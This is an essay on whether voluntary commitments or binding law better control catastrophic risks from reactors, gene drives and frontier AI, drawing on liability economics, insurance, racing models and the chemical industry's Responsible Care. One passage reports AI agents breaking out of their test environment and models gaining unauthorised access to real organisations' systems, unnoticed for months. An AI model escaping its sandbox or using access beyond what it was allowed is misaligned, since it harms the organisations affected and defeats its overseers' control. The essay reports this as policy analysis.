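Sunstein came to this position as a critic of precaution. The mild form of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty about a harm is no excuse for failing to prevent it. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) calls this form sensible but objects to the strong form, which would forbid any step that might do harm. Regulating, not regulating and every compromise between them might do harm, so the strong form, applied consistently, would forbid all of them.

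Four years later, Sunstein defended a narrower principle in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), which argues that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a small chance of an enormous loss should count. Officials may delay a precaution without justification when today's voters would pay for it and only later generations would benefit. Finally, people sometimes face what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, where they can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them.

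Many economists reject that last reason. They hold that a person can always assign an event some probability, if only by asking which bets on it they would accept. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein replies that this kind of uncertainty is real and may affect decisions about AI. The reply seems right for unprecedented events, because a probability that people are pressed to give for such an event may reflect little besides the pressure.

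Sunstein stops short of the maximin rule that Kolt drew on, which looks only at the worst case. In *Maximin* (2020) he writes that the rule is likely to reduce well-being and is attractive only in special conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. He also worries that when a technology might bring extraordinary benefits, a regulator who eliminates the worst case may also eliminate those benefits. People claim that advanced AI could bring either outcome, and Sunstein has no formula for that situation. He ends his 2024 essay with what he calls a "(mildly desperate) request for help" from decision theorists.

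### A reactor site, a set of model weights and a mosquito

The argument applies well to reactor sites, because a severe accident may force people to stay away from the surrounding land for decades, and developers can learn much of what they need to know about a site before they build. In the early 1960s the Pacific Gas and Electric Company began digging a pit for a reactor at Bodega Head in California, close to the San Andreas fault. Geologists found a fault running through the pit itself, and the company gave up the project in 1964, having lost little more than the cost of excavation. On Long Island, county officials did not decide until 1983, when the Shoreham plant was nearly complete, that residents could not evacuate the area safely. The plant cost about $6 billion and never sold power commercially.

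In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires the government to publish a statement of the environmental effects before it licenses a nuclear plant, but doesn't dictate whether to grant the license. The statement must identify any irreversible commitment of resources. Sunstein explains this duty in terms of option value, and courts have insisted that officials prepare the statement early enough for it to affect the decision. But geologists and planners can't learn everything by studying a site, and it is much harder to learn in advance how often a reactor will fail. Waiting also does harm if the country burns coal in the meantime, because the smoke will kill some people.

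The weights of an AI model are the numbers that a developer sets during training and that anyone needs to run the model. Once a developer has put them online and people have copied them, it cannot get them back, but a developer that withholds them can still publish them later. Option value therefore favours withholding them first. The developer can also learn much of what is relevant without publishing the weights, by letting people use the model through its own servers and watching what they do with it, and it can shut off access if necessary. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version in February to the largest in November, and said at the end that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

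But an irreversible release does not necessarily cause irreversible harm. If people misuse the model to send more spam, email filters may keep the loss small and releasing it may be the better choice, but filters would not limit the harm if the model helped someone make a pathogen. Withholding the model also has drawbacks, because outside researchers cannot examine its internals and smaller companies remain dependent on the developer. And if people can already download an equally capable model, the developer gains little by waiting, because withholding its own model would do little to prevent misuse.

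Self-spreading organisms are the hardest case. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London reported that one had wiped out caged populations of a malaria mosquito within 7 to 11 generations. Once such mosquitoes were released, nobody could be sure of removing them from the wild. But malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, so waiting could also cause great and irreversible harm.

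Researchers can learn from cage experiments whether the drive works, but much less about what would happen to the animals that eat mosquitoes or compete with them. A small field trial may spread beyond its site. In 1995 Australian scientists were testing a virus on penned rabbits on Wardang Island when it escaped to the mainland, where it killed millions of rabbits. Some biologists are therefore designing gene drives that should die out after a limited number of generations. If these work, a field trial would be something like the limited release worth 69.85. Until then, the case for waiting depends on how much researchers can still learn indoors, and each additional year of waiting needs a stronger justification.

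### A pause without a law

Where both conditions hold, option value gives people a good reason to hold back first and release later, but it doesn't determine who should make them hold back. The owner of a redwood forest can choose to leave it standing. OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages though no statute required it to, and a voluntary moratorium that every developer kept would yield the full 76.5 in the example. In principle, soft law can therefore achieve the delay that the argument from irreversibility supports.

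A critic who argues from the value of waiting to binding law must also assume that somebody would otherwise refuse to wait. One refusal may be enough, because if a single company releases the technology while everyone else pauses, society again faces the gamble worth 10. Sunstein's point about officials who put off costly precautions is one reason to expect such failures, but it concerns governments and could also make them slow to legislate.

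A company may also have a financial reason to refuse, because the loss of 800 falls on society. Suppose the company would keep the whole gain but go bankrupt after losing 100. Going ahead is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 to the company, and waiting is worth 76.5.

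## Harms too large for liability and reputation to deter

Bankruptcy would protect that company from most of the loss. Companies that run ordinary risks have no such protection, and they often keep voluntary rules that no regulator enforces. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the policy analyst Wildeford gives three reasons for AI companies to keep such rules. A company that ignores a practice its competitors follow may lose a negligence suit. Breaking a public promise can damage its reputation. If companies break their promises, governments may replace the voluntary rules with a law.

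Liability and reputation work well as deterrents for a restaurant chain. If the chain ignores an industry code on storing food and poisons fifty customers, it will pay damages, lose trade for months and perhaps face stricter inspections. It can foresee all this, and following the code is cheaper.

Voluntary commitments work less well when nobody monitors compliance. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, then withdrew the promise in 2025, citing competition. Wildeford observes that companies can drop such commitments for any reason and may face no penalty.

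When a possible harm is very large, the fears of liability and lost reputation weaken, because a company cannot pay more in damages, or lose more in business, than it is worth. The fear of regulation weakens less, since a legislature can respond to a small accident or a broken promise. But legislators often wait for a disaster. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam at Austin collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people.

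### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation works better to control accidents.

| Factor | Liability does better when | Regulation does better when |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The firm knows more than the regulator | The regulator knows more than the firm |
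| Ability to pay | The firm could pay for all the harm | The harm could exceed the firm's assets |
| Chance of escaping suit | Victims can tell who hurt them | The harm is slow to appear or hard to trace |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare, so courts hear few cases | The regulator can check precautions cheaply |

Shavell concluded that societies had been broadly sensible to leave everyday accidents mainly to liability and to regulate serious hazards to health and the environment.

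A laboratory knows its own freezers and staff better than any ministry does, which favours liability. But if an accident there started a pandemic, the laboratory could not pay for the harm, and investigators might never prove where the virus came from. They still disagree about the origin of Covid-19. An AI developer likewise knows more about its models than a government agency does, but that knowledge is of limited use if the developer has too little reason to act on it.

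Shavell compares two kinds of hard law, so his conclusions don't directly apply to voluntary codes. But codes get part of their force from liability, so they weaken when liability does.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who never come to court from injurers who come to court but cannot pay. If victims sue only half the time, a court can restore the incentive to take care by doubling the damages, but this adds no incentive for a firm that could not pay the original sum.

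### The judgment-proof problem

Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay all the damages it might owe. Suppose a firm worth $50 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. A precaution that costs $300 million a year would halve that chance. It would reduce society's expected loss from $1 billion a year to $500 million, so it is worth the money. But the firm can lose only $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year. The precaution would save it only $25 million a year, so a firm that cares only about profit will not take it.

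Shavell (1986) generalises this in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of care, *h* the harm, and *y* the most the firm can pay. Society does best when *x + p(x)h* is as small as possible. Under strict liability, where a firm must pay for any harm it causes however careful it was, a firm that maximises its expected wealth will minimise *x + p(x)y* instead. If *y* is far below *h*, the firm takes too little care, and if *y* is low enough, it takes none.

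A negligence rule, under which only careless firms pay, gives firms a stronger incentive than strict liability does. Taking the precaution would spare the firm in the example the whole $50 million expected loss, not just half of it. But $50 million is much less than the precaution's $300 million cost. The firm would need assets of more than $300 billion before the precaution paid for itself under negligence, and more than $600 billion under strict liability.

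The problem also affects whether a firm starts a dangerous activity. In Shavell's example, an electric company with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company can lose only its $100 million.

The fear of losing customers adds no deterrence when damages would already bankrupt a firm, because the firm would have no business left to lose. The victims of a very large accident also may not be customers, in which case they cannot punish the firm by shopping elsewhere.

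However, a firm may have more at stake than its legal liability. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, note that the Three Mile Island accident cost the reactor's owner more than it cost the public. The owner faced a cleanup bill of about $1 billion and had to borrow to buy replacement power. A company that wants to protect its reactor will therefore take many of the precautions that also protect its neighbours. This incentive works when the same events endanger the plant and the public, but it is much weaker when a company can cause enormous harm without damaging its own property, for instance by releasing a dangerous model.

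The people who run a firm also have consciences, and in a large enough catastrophe they and their families would be among the victims. The arithmetic leaves this out, so it probably exaggerates how reckless a real firm would be, but it does show that the firm has little financial reason to be careful.

### When the largest losses dominate

The example has only one size of disaster, but most dangerous activities can cause accidents of many sizes. The table shows two hypothetical activities. In the first, accidents that do ten times as much harm are a hundred times less likely, while in the second they are only five times less likely.

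| Harm | First activity: yearly chance | Expected loss | Second activity: yearly chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 10 | $100 million | 1 in 10 | $100 million |
| $10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | 1 in 50 | $200 million |
| $100 billion | 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | 1 in 250 | $400 million |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 10 million | $0.1 million | 1 in 1,250 | $800 million |
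| Total | | $111.1 million | | $1,500 million |

A firm worth $50 billion could expect to pay for more than 99 percent of the harm from the first activity, because nearly all of that harm would come from accidents the firm could afford. It could expect to pay for only 36 percent of the harm from the second. Adding a $10 trillion disaster to the second activity, at odds of 1 in 6,250, would add $1.6 billion in expected loss, more than all the smaller accidents combined. Including even larger disasters would keep raising the total.

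A distribution of losses has a fat tail when the probability of extreme losses falls slowly as the losses grow. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that losses from global warming may have a fat tail. He also accounted for people's aversion to risk. A dollar matters more to people who have almost nothing left, so the worst outcomes count for more than the dollars lost. On his assumptions, there was no upper limit to what society should pay for protection unless the analyst imposed one, and the amount then depended heavily on the limit chosen.

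William Nordhaus (2011) replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that extreme events dominate in this way only under special conditions. People must be strongly averse to risk, the tail must be very fat, and society must be unable to learn and act in time. A moderately fat tail is not enough. Statisticians would usually call the first activity in the table fat-tailed, yet its worst accidents add almost nothing to the total. Nordhaus's last condition matters especially for soft law, because a society that notices a danger early and responds can prevent the worst losses.

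His reply shows that mentioning an unlimited loss is not enough to settle a question about precautions. But it doesn't help a regulator who has to decide which of the two activities a new technology resembles. Both produce a $1 billion accident about once in ten years, so a few years of experience with small accidents would be consistent with either.

### Compulsory insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

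Insurance could in principle restore the missing incentive. Full cover for the firm in the example would cost at least $1 billion a year, because that is the expected harm. If the insurer could check whether the firm had taken the $300 million precaution, it could lower the premium by $500 million for doing so, and the firm would take the precaution.

The firm will not buy this insurance voluntarily, because $950 million of the premium would pay for harm that it could otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell therefore considers making insurance compulsory, but warns that this can reduce care. If the insurer cannot tell how well a utility trains its reactor operators, for example, a fully insured utility has less reason to train them than an uninsured one, which at least risks its own assets. An alternative is to allow only firms with enough assets to pay for the harm to operate. Shavell (2005),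 in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that both requirements can also shut out firms whose activities are worthwhile. A firm that could easily afford a premium of $1 billion a year may have far less than the $1 trillion it would need to meet an asset requirement.

The United States has required nuclear operators to carry liability insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The owner of a large power reactor must now buy $500 million of private cover for each site. If the damage from an accident exceeds that, the owners of all large reactors in the country share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the scheme (Congressional Research Service, 2025) and a possible 5 percent surcharge, the two layers total a little over $16 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at that level. If the money runs out, Congress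 must consider whether further relief is necessary, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Sixteen billion dollars is far more than most single operators could raise quickly, but it is small compared with the damage from a major accident. In 2016 the Japanese government expected compensation for the Fukushima accident to reach about 7.9 trillion yen, or roughly $70 billion, not counting dismantling the reactors. A similar claim in the United States would be more than four times the size of the pool.

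The scheme is better at compensating victims than at deterring accidents. An operator whose reactor fails pays the same into the second layer as one whose reactor is perfectly safe. Dubin and Rothwell modelled how quickly utilities would install safety equipment that the regulator had ordered without setting a deadline. When each reactor owed at most $5 million after an accident, the limit at the time, the average plant in their model waited 3.81 years. Raising the maximum to $65 million shortened the wait only to 3.58 years. When installing the equipment also cut a plant's share by 30 percent, the wait fell to 1.65 years. These results rest on assumed costs and accident rates, not the behaviour of real utilities, but they suggest that linking payments to safety matters more than enlarging the pool. Equal shares give operators a reason to police one another, but a weak one if each expects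 to pay little.

### Damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes another solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Courts cannot make developers pay adequate damages after a catastrophe, so he would have developers pay earlier, after near misses in which their systems do some harm. The developer would compensate the victim and pay punitive damages based on the catastrophic risk it had taken. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement in these cases.

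In the earlier example, the firm escapes responsibility for $950 billion of a $1 trillion loss, or an expected $950 million a year. Suppose it also has a near miss about once every ten years that does $100 million of damage. A court that added $9.5 billion in punitive damages to each near miss would recover the missing $950 million a year on average. If the precaution halved the chance of both kinds of accident, it would save the firm about $505 million a year, so the firm would pay $300 million for it.

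The proposal works only if near misses are fairly common. If they came once a century, the award would have to be $95 billion, which the firm could not pay either. Near misses must also have the same causes as the catastrophe, or the firm will spend its money preventing the wrong accidents. And somebody has to suffer a loss and sue, so a failure that hurts nobody goes unpunished.

Awards this large may also be unconstitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 95 times the compensation. The Court has let judges consider potential as well as actual harm, which gives Weil an argument, but he would have to extend that reasoning a long way. An award of $9.5 billion would also give firms a powerful reason to conceal near misses that everyone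 else could learn from.

### Whether insurers can price an AI catastrophe

Courts applying Weil's approach would need to know roughly how likely a catastrophe was, and so would insurers covering one. Tournas and Bowman (2021), in *AI Insurance*, expect insurers to become early "quasi-regulators" of AI, setting terms and refusing cover where governments have no rules. They cite nanotechnology, where Munich Re and Swiss Re published reports on the risks in the early 2000s and Lexington Insurance launched a special policy for makers of nanomaterials in 2010. The policy seems to have disappeared, perhaps because nobody had reported significant claims. Tournas and Bowman expect insurers to adjust their terms for AI as claims accumulate. This is reasonable for faulty medical software, but insurers cannot wait for claims data before setting terms for catastrophes.

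In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) explain why the estimate is so hard to make. An insurer's simplest catastrophe model combines how often events happen with how much each one costs. When a drug is new, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and only need to learn how often the drug causes it. But nobody can list all the events that belong in a model of catastrophes from the most advanced AI, let alone assign them probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost, with both repeating the exercise as they learn.

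*Dark Speculation* cites terrorism insurance as a precedent. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. But the government specified the bomb, the street corner and the wind, and did not ask how likely such an attack was, which would be much harder to estimate. The paper offers a method that insurers could try, but it is not yet evidence that they can price these risks.

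Cristian Trout (2024) is more hopeful in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, which recommends compulsory insurance for frontier AI developers, modelled on nuclear insurance. He expects insurers with little claims history to study how accidents might happen, monitor the companies they cover and press for stricter regulation. Nuclear insurers also had little claims history, but they cover only the first $500 million at each site, so they have never had to price a full-scale disaster. Even within that limit, they seem to have disagreed with the regulator about the risk. Dubin and Rothwell calculated that premiums in the 1980s implied an accident rate at least thirty times the regulator's estimate, unless the insurance was extremely expensive to administer.

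Some insurers are becoming less willing to cover even much smaller AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability policies. Such exclusions suggest that insurers won't rush to cover the largest AI risks, though excluding a risk doesn't prove that it is impossible to price.

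Almost all of these repairs need hard law. The U.S. Code (2018) requires the nuclear regulator to make operators join the industry pool, and Weil's damages would need either a statute or a change in how courts apply the common law. Anyone who relies on these repairs to defend soft law therefore accepts binding rules about who pays. Such rules can still leave the choice of precautions to firms and their insurers, who might well adopt an industry guideline. But if a legislature demands more cover than anyone will sell, it effectively bans the activity. If it demands less, the public bears the rest of the risk, as it does with reactors, and so has its own reason to insist on precautions.

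## Risk concentrated in a few developers

A company has little financial reason to prevent a catastrophe if the damages would bankrupt it long before it had paid them in full, but its rivals may have their own reasons to make it careful. Only a handful of companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Defenders of soft law can argue that such a small group can police itself. Critics can answer that these companies are competing too hard to restrain one another, and that one careless company may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

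### How a small group can police itself

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that groups often fail to provide things that benefit all their members, because each member would rather let the others pay. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) summarises his argument that a large group needs penalties to prevent this, but that one member of a small group may value the shared benefit enough to pay more than its share. Suppose a safety programme would cost $100 million a year and save an industry $1 billion. In an industry of five equal companies, each would save $200 million, so any one of them would profit even if it paid the whole bill, whereas in an industry of a hundred, each would save only $10 million and none would pay alone.

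Companies in one industry may also share a reputation. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1989 with a code of conduct called Responsible Care. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) studied how 92 smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other firms with chemical operations. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their value. Between Bhopal and Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1 percent, and after Responsible Care, almost nothing.

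After Bhopal, chemical companies had good reason to care how their competitors ran their plants. But a trade association can protect share prices by reassuring people, without making any plant safer. Barnett and King suggest that Responsible Care worked partly this way, through plant tours and quick explanations after accidents.

AI developers do sometimes learn from a rival's failure. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of their test environment. Anthropic found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. But OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May and did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. If a company's own staff can miss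 a danger for two months, its rivals have little chance of noticing it from outside.

A group that detects carelessness may also be unable to punish it. King and Lenox note that antitrust law, which bars competitors from colluding, often limits the penalties that firms in an industry can impose on one another. If five AI companies agreed to slow down and penalise anyone who broke the agreement, they might need a statute to make the arrangement lawful.

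### One careless developer

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that a shared benefit is not always the sum of individual contributions. Under his weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. If several landowners each build a stretch of an island's sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. The economist Scott Barrett has applied the idea to smallpox, which could spread again from any country that still had it. Eradication therefore depended on the last country to eliminate the disease, which was Somalia in 1977.

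A weakest-link risk depends mostly on the least careful participant. Suppose five AI developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and these risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a disaster that year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 percent.

| Yearly risk at each of five developers | Total risk in one year | Total risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
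| All at 1% | 4.9% | 39% |
| All at 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Four at 0.1%, one at 1% | 1.4% | 13% |

In the last row, the careless developer accounts for about 1 of the 1.4 percentage points. The yearly risk would fall only to 1 percent if the four careful developers shut down, but to 0.5 percent if the careless one became as careful as the others.

These figures are less discouraging for voluntary agreements than the sea wall comparison. If four of the five companies keep an agreement, the total risk still falls from 4.9 to 1.4 percent, whereas one low stretch of wall makes the four high ones useless. How much the agreement helps depends on how careless the fifth company is. If its yearly risk is 10 percent, the others' care makes little difference, because the total is 10.4 percent even when they stay at 0.1 percent.

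The weakest-link rule also gives people a reason to cooperate. A landowner who neglects his stretch of the wall floods his own land, so he cannot rely on his neighbours alone. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* reports that laboratory experiments supported the prediction that people free ride least under this rule. The evidence was strongest when players chose in turn.

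But the landowner saves only money by building a low wall. A developer that skips safety tests may also reach the market before its rivals, which gives it an extra reason to be careless.

### Racing when everyone would lose

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

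Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so its expected utility rises by *εse/µ*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, which lowers its expected utility by *ε/n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s = µ/(en)*. If that figure is 1 or more, they choose complete safety.

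More teams make the contest more dangerous because each team is less likely to win and so gives less weight to the harm it would do if it won. The table shows the chance of disaster when *µ* is 1.

| | Enmity 1, nobody's capability known | Enmity 0.5, nobody's capability known | Enmity 1, everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 0% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 60% | 83% |

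Teams in this model cut safety because they would otherwise lose the race, even though every team loses everything in a disaster. They already cannot leave the loss to others, so making developers buy insurance would not remove this danger, though a premium that rose with the risk might reduce it.

The last column is a problem for the small-group argument, which relies on companies watching one another. But the teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are, not how careful they are, and they have no way to make or enforce an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce the danger by building trust, merging or agreeing on common aims.

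The percentages also depend heavily on *µ*, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If five teams with an enmity of 1 did not know their capabilities and *µ* were 5 or more, all of them would choose complete safety without any rule. The model also assumes that the contest ends when the first AI is built. Several companies have sold competing AI models for years, so this assumption describes only a later stage of the competition, if any.

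Rosenbacke and colleagues see a similar problem among real developers. Each company can slow its own work but not its rivals', so one that pauses alone may lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer. In February 2026 Anthropic changed its safety framework so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

### Promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who, unlike those teams, can make promises and punish those who break them. In the model, two developers compete for a large prize, and each works either safely or unsafely throughout. Safe work costs more, and unsafe work is *s* times as fast. With probability *p*, a developer that works unsafely suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained. Strategies spread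 through a population of such developers because less successful developers tend to copy more successful ones.

When the prize is large, the two developers together do better by working safely if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but competition leads them to work safely only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work (*s* = 1.5), these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When *p* is between the two thresholds, the developers end up working unsafely, although both would gain if neither did.

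Han and colleagues then let each pair of developers promise to work safely. The promise counts only if both make it. If one breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution can slow the offender down. A developer that does this also loses some of its own speed. Nobody can punish a developer that made no promise.

Promises worked well in the range where developers needed them. In the lower part of that range, the most successful strategy was to promise, keep the promise, punish cheats, and work unsafely against anyone who refused to promise, so developers that refused gained no lead. In the upper part, most developers worked safely even without promising. However, when punishment was inefficient, some developers promised and then cheated.

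The alternative, punishing all unsafe work whether or not anyone had promised to avoid it, sometimes deterred risks that were worth taking. This supports the claim that joining an agreement can be voluntary, but not that the agreement can go unenforced. Han and colleagues suggest using legal contracts to secure compliance, and a promise that a court can enforce is not soft law, even if it was made voluntarily.

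A more serious limitation, for catastrophic harm, is that a disaster in this model hurts only the developer that causes it. With the figures above, a race with a 30 percent chance of disaster counts as good for society. If a disaster would also kill large numbers of bystanders, safe development would be better for society even at 1 percent. But the developers' own gains and losses would not change, so below 33 percent both would still prefer to race, and neither would have a reason to promise anything. Voluntary commitments would thus fail where the probability of disaster is low and most of the harm falls on other people, as is the case for many of the dangers that worry critics of soft law.

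If a company makes no promise, retaliating by refusing to work safely with it also puts the public at greater risk.

### What happened under Responsible Care

Chemical companies that joined Responsible Care had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices, on matters from emergency planning to pollution. The codes required members to reduce waste but did not specify by how much. Members assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider checked their reports. A board member of the trade association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and at the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

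King and Lenox tested whether the programme nevertheless improved members' behaviour. They used the emissions that 3,606 American chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below the estimated norm for its size and line of business.

Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. From 1990 to 1996, members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a test that relies on the few firms that joined or quit during those years. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that membership sped up improvement, but only weak reason to think it slowed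 improvement. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

Later research makes the record more mixed. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents. One method put the reduction at 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent, and another put it at 0.66 accidents. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but both methods found a reduction.

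The difference between pollution and accidents makes sense if companies mainly follow codes that serve their own interests. Like the owner of Three Mile Island, a chemical company pays heavily for an accident at its own plant, while its routine emissions mostly harm other people.

King and Lenox suspected that an industry code needs penalties from well-informed outsiders. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that impartial checks also seem necessary. Responsible Care began to require outside certification in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, compared participating and non-participating plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant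 effect of certification on accidents. Inspection may achieve little if companies that fail it face no consequences.

None of this transfers easily to five AI developers. The sample included 130 Responsible Care members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, so a member that made little effort could hope to escape notice. Five companies can watch one another more closely, and each has a larger stake in the group's reputation. But chemical companies were not competing for a single enormous prize. The law also required them to publish figures that outsiders could use to compare them, whereas AI developers publish no similar inventory of dangerous behaviour.

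Having only a few developers may not be enough to make soft law work. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the reactor operators' own safety body, which had fewer members but also less competition among them and the backing of a regulator.

### Fewer companies to inspect

Concentration also makes binding rules cheaper to enforce, which favours regulation over liability in Shavell's comparison. Inspectors can spend far longer at each company if they have five to visit rather than 1,500. A legislature can also exempt small firms, which partly answers the worry, repeated by Han and colleagues, that heavy regulation would shut out start-ups and leave the market to a few large companies.

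The developers have already agreed to some inspection. In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access like its employees have, and OpenAI made the same commitment. That would let outsiders see much more, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that evaluators at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. A statute could give evaluators the power to do so.

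But a small group of developers can also resist a statute more easily. By Olson's reasoning, five large companies can organise a lobbying campaign more easily than a hundred small ones. Barnett and King note that an industry body may avoid penalties by lobbying instead of improving its members' performance.

An exemption for small firms also needs a dividing line, and a company may become dangerous without crossing it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported results close to those of leading American models for its V3 model, released in December 2024, whose training took about a third of that number by a common rule of thumb. The rule multiplies the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers)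 the model uses for each token, and then by six. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and uses 37 billion parameters for each, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Companies like this are fast followers, which can reach much the same capability as the leaders soon afterwards with less computing power. Suppose a law kept the yearly risk at each of the five largest developers to 0.1 percent but exempted a sixth with a risk of 1 percent. The total would be 1.5 percent, compared with 0.5 percent from the five alone.

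Legislators can narrow the gap by basing a rule on what a model can do, or by letting officials add companies to the list. The AI Act allows the European Commission to designate a model that falls below the threshold. Officials can do this only if they know what smaller companies are building, so a duty to report may have to reach more companies than a duty to take expensive precautions. Fast followers are a problem for voluntary agreements too, because a company that hopes to overtake the leaders can decline to join.

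## Nuclear safety: voluntary standards, treaties and licences

Nuclear power carries a risk of catastrophe, has few operators, and has been governed by a mixture of soft and hard law for about seventy years. The United States never relied on soft law alone, because Congress required a licence for civilian reactors in 1954, three years before the country's first full-scale nuclear power plant opened. International safety norms, however, were nearly all soft until 1986. American reactor operators have also had their own safety body since 1979, which inspects and rates their plants but has no legal power to close one.

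### From guidelines to conventions

Before the Chernobyl accident, international nuclear law consisted mostly of technical recommendations, which were binding only if countries wrote them into their own laws or treaties, according to the Peace Palace Library's *30 Years after Chernobyl*. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had issued five codes of practice and 55 safety guides for nuclear power plants. Aviation and shipping had long had binding international rules. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), IAEA lawyers Rautenbach, Tonhauser and Wetherall explain that aeroplanes and ships travel between countries while a reactor stays in one, so governments regarded reactor safety as a domestic matter.

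Fallout can cross borders, and in the 1960s governments discussed a treaty on helping one another after a nuclear accident, but gave it up as unattainable. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 revived the idea. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States jointly proposed that the IAEA convene government representatives to draft a convention. The prevailing view was that a treaty would take too long and that advisory norms should come first, perhaps as the basis for a later treaty. The IAEA published guidelines on mutual assistance in January 1984 and guidelines on reporting accidents a year later.

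The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) are very mildly worded. Neighbouring states "may wish to consider" arranging to warn each other. Experts and observers from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union, took part in the meetings that produced the guidelines.

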